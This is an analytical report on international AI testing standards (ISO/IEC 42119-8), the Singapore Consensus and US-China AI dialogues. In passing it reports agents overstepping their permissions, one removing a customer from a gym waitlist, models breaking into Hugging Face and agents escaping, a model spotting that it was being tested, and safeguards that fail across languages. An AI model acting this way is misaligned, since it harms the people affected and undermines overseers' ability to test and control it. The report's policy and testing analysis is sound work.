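The standard is for systems that take written prompts and answer in writing, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents or write code. It covers two main ways of testing them. In benchmarking, a tester asks a fixed set of questions and scores the answers against criteria chosen in advance. In red teaming, people or other models improvise prompts to try to make the system misbehave.

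The proposal, which the British standards body BSI has published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, says that testers follow inconsistent methods and that model developers increasingly want common ones. The standard would explain what each method can and cannot find, how to interpret the results and what to document, so that others can reproduce and compare them.

The drafters chose not to set a minimum number of prompts, which makes comparison harder. If a system fails on a share p of n randomly chosen prompts, the standard error of that share is

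SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives harmful answers to 5 of 100 prompts. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent. A second laboratory that found 8 failures in 100 prompts would therefore have little reason to conclude that the chatbot was worse than the first laboratory had found. With 2,000 prompts and the same 5 per cent failure rate, the range would shrink to roughly 4 to 6 per cent.

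China's standard for generative AI services sets minimum numbers of test questions. Leaving such minimums out of an international standard is defensible, because testers need far more prompts to find a rare, catastrophic failure than a common, minor one. But the international standard should at least require testers to report how many prompts they used and how uncertain the result is.

James Gealy of SaferAI edits the text, according to Z/Yen. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes safety benchmarks, also contributes to it. MLCommons knows the subject well, but it has an interest in the outcome because two other standards in the series already cite its benchmarks as examples.

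The vote on starting Singapore's testing standard project closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025. Singapore's announcement, IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), still described the proposal as new on the day the April meeting opened. ISO lists the project at stage 20.00, with a draft prepared by the working group, so national bodies still have to comment and vote.

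Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), told the meeting that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). If the project used the full 36 months that ISO and IEC normally allow, it would reach its final vote around September 2028.

### Dangerous capabilities or ordinary quality

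The proposal concentrates on ordinary quality and lists false answers, toxic content, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data as the risks to test for. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although it says that "quality" includes safety and that red teaming can reveal a system's potential for misuse.

The finished standard could still help developers test for dangerous capabilities, because much of the method is the same for any hazard. A team testing whether a chatbot helps people grow a virus also has to choose prompts, record the model's settings and decide what counts as a failure. The drafters want their text to complement the Alibaba-led guide to generative AI risks, whose early outline does cover weapons and loss of control. A developer could then use the Chinese-led document to identify hazards and the Singaporean one to test for them.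 Nothing published about either project includes a pass mark.

AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* describes the standard as covering "advanced LLMs", and Gealy's work on catastrophic risk makes it more likely that the draft goes beyond the original list. But an editor would find it hard to remove two of the proposal's limits without changing its scope. The red teaming covers only attacks through prompts, so it would not show how easily someone could retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. The standard also covers systems that produce text, so it would be a poor fit for an agent that breaks out of a test environment and enters another company's computers.

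*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports the October release of a separate starter kit for agents, which checks how an agent reached a result as well as whether the result was right. In one recent incident, an agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list. A test that looked only at the outcome might have counted this as a success, but a tester using the kit would also examine the agent's logs, its use of tools and whether it kept within its permissions.

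These projects also serve Singapore's economy. In October the country accredited its first five private AI testing firms, and Chee describes the recent tools as part of an effort to build Singapore's global reputation as a place to test AI safety. A small trading country would want one widely accepted test even if the United States and China were on good terms. The proposal gives technical and commercial reasons and does not mention rivalry, so there is little basis for saying rivalry caused or accelerated it.

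### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has had more success getting American and Chinese experts to name severe dangers together. It brought AI safety researchers to a conference in April 2025, which produced the first Singapore Consensus, and held a second in May 2026. The latest edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), presents itself as a scientific agreement on research, not a policy document.

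More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in their individual capacities, so no company or government signed it. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Others came from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes, the EU's AI Office and the Chinese government research institute CAICT, but no contributor came from a US government body.

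The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The contributors do not rank every topic, and some disagree about the order, but they call three priorities critical:

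- preventing misuse, and recovering from it, particularly cyberattacks, sexual abuse imagery and biological or chemical harm
- making open-weight models safer as they approach the abilities of the best closed ones
- finding tests and controls that work on models that resist oversight

On weapons, the contributors recommend measuring how much a model helps an attacker, setting practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and filtering dangerous material out of training data. They also want companies worldwide to screen orders for synthetic DNA. On loss of control, they ask for "clear, operationalizable red lines".

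The third priority matters for Singapore's own testing standard. Casper and Mindermann cite an outside evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which the evaluators did not trust the results as evidence of the model's real behaviour because it so often remarked that it was being tested. A widely used benchmark may be especially easy for a model to recognise. The drafters of 42119-8 will have to balance results that anyone can reproduce against tests that models cannot anticipate.

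A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, several of which would have helped with the gym booking. "Least privilege" would have prevented the agent from changing other people's bookings. "Auditability" would have let the gym trace what happened, and "interruptibility" would have let someone stop the agent partway through. The other principles are traceable identity, validated deployment, resilience to attack, stability when many agents interact, monitoring during use, legibility and human oversight. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that some are much easier to put into practice than others, and that methods for groups of interacting agents are still immature.

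Four of Singapore's five newly accredited testing firms also had people among the contributors. The contributors describe independent testers as important for turning research into practice. The firms stand to gain from that view, but it is reasonable.

### The institutes' network and the International AI Safety Report

The United States launched the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a title that is easier for the current US government to support.

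The members have run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. Singapore helped lead the first exercise, in November 2024, and a second in early 2025 that tested safeguards in ten languages. The second suited Singapore, where people use several languages every day, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Malay. A third exercise in 2025 examined agents, including how to measure their hacking abilities. The proposal for 42119-8 cites the first two as examples of how institutes combine testing methods, so some of the network's experience has reached a committee in which China has a vote.

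That route is indirect. Because China is outside the network, its testers cannot compare results with members during an exercise, and members learn less about how Chinese testers work. It is also hard to be a neutral broker in a network that the United States founded and whose American and British members jointly assess Chinese models.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, more than 100 independent experts guided the second edition, with nominations from over 30 countries and international organisations.

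The second edition covers malicious use of AI, including help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, as well as malfunctions and wider effects on society. Because it proposes no policies, governments that disagree about regulation can more easily accept its summary of the evidence, but each can then draw its own conclusions.

### What the other middle powers contribute

Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have each made a different contribution. The last column of the table shows how many posts each country holds among the 19 officers, from the chair to the working groups' convenors, listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

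| Country | A concrete contribution | Posts in SC 42 |
|---|---|---:|
| United Kingdom | Inspect, free software for testing models, which the 42119-8 proposal cites | 2 |
| Japan | A red-teaming guide from its AI Safety Institute (October 2024), which the proposal also cites | 3 |
| South Korea | Co-hosting the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 AI companies made the same safety commitments | 0 |
| Canada | Yoshua Bengio's leadership of the International AI Safety Report | 0 |

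Britain has the most direct influence on Singapore's standard, because British experts hold both convenor posts in the joint working group that is drafting it. The Seoul summit is the best example of brokerage in the table. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) committed there to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits, though each company would choose its own. Canada's contribution depends heavily on one scientist's reputation, so another government could not easily copy it.

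### Do both sides trust the brokers?

Singapore has the strongest claim to be trusted by both the United States and China. Experts from leading American and Chinese companies contributed to its Consensus, and ANSI helped Singapore train Southeast Asian officials during the April meeting. Both countries' attendance at that meeting is weaker evidence, because they take part in SC 42 wherever it meets.

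The other four are American allies, and China has reason to doubt their neutrality. Britain excluded Huawei from its 5G networks and joined most of the American objections in SC 42 in October 2024. Chinese experts may respect British testing without regarding Britain as impartial.

A neutral sponsor does not guarantee American support, since most of those objections were to projects with Indian editors. SC 42 also took up the Alibaba-led guide even though the idea came from China. Rivals in this committee evidently judge some proposals on their content, so a broker is less necessary there than the thesis assumes. A broker probably adds more at summits and scientific conferences, where the choice of host affects who will come.

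### Do they have the expertise?

Middle powers and smaller countries already do much of SC 42's work. Ireland holds four of the 19 posts, as many as the United States, while China holds one. Singapore holds none, but a country can broker a project without supplying all the experts. Singapore started one whose editor is in France and whose convenors are in Britain.

Expertise in testing for the most dangerous capabilities is harder to get from others, because testers need access to the newest models. Even Britain's AI Security Institute could not count on that access in 2026, and Singapore's institute is in no stronger position to demand it. The brokers know enough to write good testing methods, but their knowledge of frontier models could go out of date if American companies stopped cooperating.

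### Do neutral texts keep their safety content?

A neutral text can keep its safety content, at least when it imposes few requirements. The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in some detail. The proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, which is meant to become a formal document with requirements, lists much milder risks.

That difference does not prove that the proposal was diluted. The Consensus is about research on severe risks, whereas the proposal is meant to fill a gap in testing everyday products, and nobody has shown that negotiators removed weapons from an earlier version. The proposal also went to a vote more than a year before the 2026 Consensus appeared. The draft that national bodies eventually receive will be better evidence. If it includes an example of testing for biological misuse, the more severe hazards will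 have carried over from a scientific report into a standard.

### The objection that brokers choose easy subjects

A sceptic could still say that brokers succeed only because they choose uncontroversial subjects. Singapore's standard describes how to test but sets no limit, and the International AI Safety Report avoids recommendations. Casper and Mindermann openly look for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by cooperating, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. If rivals agree only when nobody has to give anything up, their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do when safety required a sacrifice.

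The objection is largely right about obligations. Of these efforts, only the promises that companies made in Seoul commit developers to withhold a dangerous model, and each company decides what is too dangerous.

The 2026 Consensus links open-weight models to many misuse incidents and warns that people can remove their safeguards, although some contributors work for companies, including Alibaba, that publish such models. It also calls for research into hardware that could prove a company or state was keeping its promises, which would be useful mainly for agreements between parties that distrust each other. It rejects the idea of AI as an "adversarial race between global powers", although the US and Chinese governments often describe it in those terms. Individual experts can say such things more freely than diplomats, so the Consensus is evidence of scientific agreement more than of political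 willingness.

Agreement on easy subjects can also prepare governments to negotiate harder ones. If two governments measure a model's help with biological weapons in different ways, they cannot agree on how much help is too much, because they would not know whether they meant the same amount. A common method of measurement removes that obstacle, though it does not give either government a reason to accept a limit.

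Singapore could attempt something harder by asking SC 42 to define a test result above which a developer should not publish a model's weights. Alibaba and Meta would both have something to lose, so support from the American and Chinese delegations would be much stronger evidence for the broker thesis than another agreement on how to document a test.

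## Standards committees as a channel between American and Chinese experts

Singapore's testing standard and the Alibaba-led guide both depend on American and Chinese engineers working on the same documents in SC 42. Some people value that contact apart from the standards it produces, because they hope engineers who argue over a draft will learn how the other side handles dangerous AI, even when their governments rarely talk. The two countries' experts meet, and some ideas have passed from international texts into Chinese ones, but safety measures that came out of a conversation between an American and a Chinese expert are much harder to find.

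### Who is in the room

Reported numbers of Chinese experts range from just over 100 to nearly 400 because the reports differ in scope. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) gives the lower figure, which covers only SC 42. Chinese experts had joined all five of SC 42's working groups, six joint groups and two temporary ones. A year later, People's Daily Overseas Edition reported nearly 400 for all of ISO and IEC's work on AI.

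The newspaper also gave a figure of 155 for SC 42, but its Chinese unit (人次) counts registrations, so a person who joins two groups may count twice. About 100 people averaging one and a half registrations each would produce that total. None of these figures measures participation, since a registered expert can stay silent or never attend.

Chinese experts lead two of SC 42's five working groups, those on data and on computational approaches. SC 42's 2025 business plan listed only one Chinese officer, so the second appointment was probably recent. Groups with Irish or British convenors do most of the safety drafting. Of the 11 SC 42 texts that SESEC lists as Chinese-led, only TS 8200, on controlling automated systems, and the guide to generative AI risks are mainly about safety.

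American participation is harder to count. The United States held four of the 19 posts in the business plan, but that is weak evidence of who attends working groups. The US Commerce Department noted in the Federal Register (2024) that standards bodies identify the country behind a proposal but that participants' company affiliations are generally not known. An engineer from Anthropic or Google DeepMind could therefore take part without appearing in any public list, although participants told Roberts and Ziosi in interviews that OpenAI was largely absent.

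China's own committees offer Americans less contact. According to SESEC, Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two parts of China's national standard on large models. People's Daily Overseas Edition lists regular channels on AI standards with the EU, Russia and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but none with the United States. China and Russia are jointly studying how to test the abilities of large models. The newspaper mentions American industry's interest in a Chinese-proposed standard, but that standard concerns smart warehouses. SC 42 is therefore more important for contact with Americans than with Russians or Europeans, who have other ways to reach Chinese standards experts.

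### What an American engineer may share

Suppose an engineer from an American software company joins a working group on AI testing that includes a Huawei engineer. Huawei is on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it anything that US export rules cover. Those rules cover technical information as well as goods, so explaining a design in a meeting can count as an export.

The Commerce Department has changed the rules for standards meetings several times:

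| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei goes on the Entity List. Six days later, a temporary licence allows American companies to keep working with it on 5G standards. |
| June 2020 | Companies may share some low-level technology with Huawei in a recognised standards organisation. |
| September 2022 | The permission extends to many other listed companies and to a wider range of standards work. |
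| July 2024 | Export rules no longer apply to qualifying standards work, whichever listed company is present. |

The first two exemptions left many companies unsure what they could say. Other listed firms attended the same meetings as Huawei, and American participants stopped sharing information. The 2022 rule also left a large gap, because the department had listed more than 400 organisations since June 2020 under provisions the rule did not cover. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting a listed company might attend.

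The 2024 rule sets two conditions. The technology must be of low sensitivity, meaning it is either not on the department's control list or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, with an exception for certain cryptography. The work must also concern a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. Standards that people have to pay for count as published, so ISO and IEC texts qualify.

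Under that rule, the American engineer could explain to the Huawei engineer how to choose test prompts, score the answers and report uncertainty. Sharing detailed design data for an advanced chip would still require a licence. An informal conversation about how the American company trains its models might also need one, because the exemption covers only what people share for the sake of the standard. The department issued the 2024 text as an interim rule, open to revision, and a cautious company lawyer might still prefer that the engineer say very little.

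Rivalry with China led the United States to restrict these conversations and later to reopen them. The department concluded that losing American influence over standards threatened national security more than sharing low-level technology did. It feared that other countries would write the standards without American companies, which would then have to build products to foreign specifications.

One commenter also argued for reopening standards bodies on safety grounds, warning that large listed companies might keep the security flaws they discovered to themselves if they were shut out. If a Huawei engineer found a way to make a widely used type of AI agent ignore its limits, American companies would want to know.

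Export controls have also affected where people meet. The department acknowledged that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place for meetings because its rules made discussion less open. A Chinese expert invited to a meeting in California may also not get a visa in time, though there is little public information on how many experts miss AI meetings for this reason. SC 42 met in Versailles in October 2024 and in Singapore in April 2026, so neither delegation had to travel to the other's country. Experts can join online without a visa, but a session that starts at nine in the morning in California starts around midnight in Beijing.

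### The government dialogue and incident channel

Official talks have been less regular than committee meetings. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares to setting up the table. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Camp and Bachman of the American government's Sandia National Laboratories call the results modest. The main achievement was an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new government dialogue until May 2026.

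That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Their omission probably made agreement easier. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two sides had agreed to create a dialogue and an incident channel.

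The American and Chinese governments used different names for the technology when they announced their dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, relayed the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it AI. The two governments' announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are otherwise almost identical. This difference is harmless, but officials exchanging an urgent warning would need to agree on what counts as an incident.

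Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. For example, it is not obvious whether Washington would have told Beijing in July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an American company. Nearly two months after Berkowitz wrote, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

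The American and Chinese governments could use the fields from SC 42's early project on AI incident reports in their alerts to each other. A standard would reduce the chance that one side misread the other's message, but the governments would still have to decide when an incident was serious enough to report.

The November talks were supposed to go further. Before travelling to Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would address frontier safety more directly than almost anything SC 42 has published, but neither government appears to have announced any results by early December.

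After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A promise that exists only in one official's account is easy to abandon, and engineers have no specific requirement to test systems against.

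### Unofficial dialogues, CnAISDA and WAICO

Experts also meet outside government. Participants in a Track 2 dialogue are private individuals, often former officials, while a Track 1.5 dialogue includes serving officials. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held Track 2 talks on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

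Some of this work concerns the most severe risks. In November 2025, more than 30 people met in Dubai for the 13th round of a dialogue on AI and international security. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and worked through specific scenarios. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that this improved their understanding of each other's terms for "loss of control", though CISS was itself one of the participating institutions. That understanding is useful preparation for a shared definition, but it doesn't yet give engineers one they could use in a test.

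Other dialogues cover AI alongside trade and technology. A Track 2 group on the digital economy held off-the-record discussions in Beijing in October 2025 and produced a written consensus (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025)). MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in August 2026 for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda.

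Camp and Bachman want more scientists and technical experts in these dialogues so that participants can identify technical problems and work on solutions. Standards committees already have plenty of engineers, but fewer of them seem to work on frontier models, and much of the committees' agenda covers other subjects. Committee members who know how to write test procedures could work on problems raised in a dialogue on loss of control.

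China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a partial counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the government research institute CAICT. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

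CnAISDA and the American testing centre are poorly matched. The American centre tests models, but it is also instructed to evaluate adversaries' systems and secure American dominance of standards. CnAISDA's purpose is to talk to foreigners, but it did not test models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it. Some of its members do, and their tests include whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. American testers who wanted to compare methods would probably learn more from those members than from CnAISDA itself. Singer and colleagues also saw political obstacles to contact, including hawkish attitudes in both countries and uncertainty about the American centre's future.

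The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is meant to have a much wider membership. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs invited every country to join and reported that representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations had attended a related meeting in Shanghai. Attending did not make them members, so the figure is weak evidence of support for WAICO. The organisation would do little to increase contact between Chinese and American experts unless the United States took part.

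### The 2024 proposal for safety institutes

Some researchers wanted the government AI safety institutes to take a leading part in standards work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed three groups of countries that could work in parallel, and rated each on responsiveness (how well it could keep up with AI), legitimacy (how widely people would accept its standards) and expertise.

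| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, such as the US, EU, Britain and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models | The institutes' network runs joint tests but has no known common threshold |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans | The two governments have agreed on an incident channel, without an evident role for the institutes |
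| A global membership like SC 42's | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work internally | SC 42 is drafting a testing standard whose proposal cites the institutes' joint tests |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but their choice of incidents as a subject for the United States and China has held up well. Two years later, incidents were one of the few AI subjects on which the two governments agreed to create something new.

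The plan for the institutes has fared worse. They were meant to take part in all three groupings and keep the work consistent. China had no institute when the paper appeared, and the one it later created is not suited to that role. The American institute changed its name and mission. The Treasury Secretary led the American side of the talks on the incident channel, so the channel's procedures may not match what testers have learned.

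### What can be traced to committee contact

The clearest borrowing is from international standards into Chinese ones. In October 2025, China published GB/T 46347, a national standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks. SESEC reports that the standard's description of the risk-management process draws on ISO/IEC 23894. The Chinese drafters added their own risk levels and a way to calculate them. INCITS had adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged in the United States, so companies in both countries can now follow partly similar procedures.

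This is common ground, but it is weak evidence that meeting is valuable, because the drafters could have bought the published ISO/IEC 23894 standard without speaking to an American. The standard also contains no test for dangerous capabilities.

The Alibaba-led international guide provides better evidence because Alibaba Cloud's experts contribute to it and are also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on the same subject, which borrows the guide's framework. If an American persuaded them in SC 42 to add a hazard or correct a weak safeguard, they could make the same change in the Chinese draft.

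Standards committees may not convey much of the detail between American and Chinese experts. An Alibaba Cloud expert told a Chinese standards meeting in December 2025 that the international specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China and would need substantial changes. Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard urgently, even before the ISO/IEC version, partly to gain what SESEC calls a "first-mover advantage". Publishing first would leave less time to learn from foreign comments.

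No safety clause, test method or definition in these AI texts can yet be traced publicly to an exchange between American and Chinese experts. Such evidence could resemble the record of the 2022 Wi-Fi dispute, in which IEEE engineers answered Chinese comments in writing and accepted one of them. SC 42 normally keeps its working papers private, so similar exchanges about AI may have happened out of public view. At least one SC 42 project has had both a Chinese and an American editor, who could hardly have edited the text together without discussing it.

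### Frontier systems and the fear of leaks

Sceptics doubt that committees can pass on much about frontier AI, and so far they have been largely right. The people who know most about the newest models seem to attend rarely, and a standard takes years to finish. Chinese drafters learned of the agents that escaped in July 2026 much faster from published accounts, in time for the September version of TC260's framework.

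Chinese engineers may also depend less on foreign testing methods. Yang Lei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told the December 2025 meeting that Chinese AI had relied on chips, models and evaluation methods from abroad. According to SESEC, Yang described a move to a "closed-loop" system in which China would develop all of these itself. That could make Chinese experts less interested in international tests, but it would also give American experts more to learn from their Chinese counterparts, because Chinese methods would no longer be versions of ones Americans already knew.

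Committees still have the advantage over summits of meeting regularly. SC 42 holds two full meetings a year, while two years passed between the first government dialogue on AI and the agreement to start another. Engineers who already know each other can also sort out technical misunderstandings more easily than strangers can.

Others fear that experts reveal too much at such meetings. An American who explained how to test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons might reveal which questions produce dangerous answers, or how to get more out of a model than its developer intended. The 2024 export rule offers only partial protection because it classifies technology by the government's control list, and a new way to bypass a model's safeguards could be dangerous without being on any list.

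A committee can reduce this risk by standardising the method and leaving out the dangerous material. For example, a standard could require testers to compare novices who use a model with novices who do not, and to report how many people took part. Each laboratory would keep its own test questions secret. Nobody would need to share model weights or training code, and anything in the final text would be public anyway. The greater danger is informal talk about why an earlier test failed, though experts are also likely to learn the most from each other in those conversations.

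The two objections cannot both apply at full strength, because little can leak if frontier developers stay away and everyone else repeats what is already public. Meetings attended by the developers' best testers would be more useful but would carry a real risk of leaks. Warnings about failures are probably the information most worth sharing despite that risk. A flaw in widely used agent software can harm companies in both countries, and each country's engineers can repair their own systems once they know about it.
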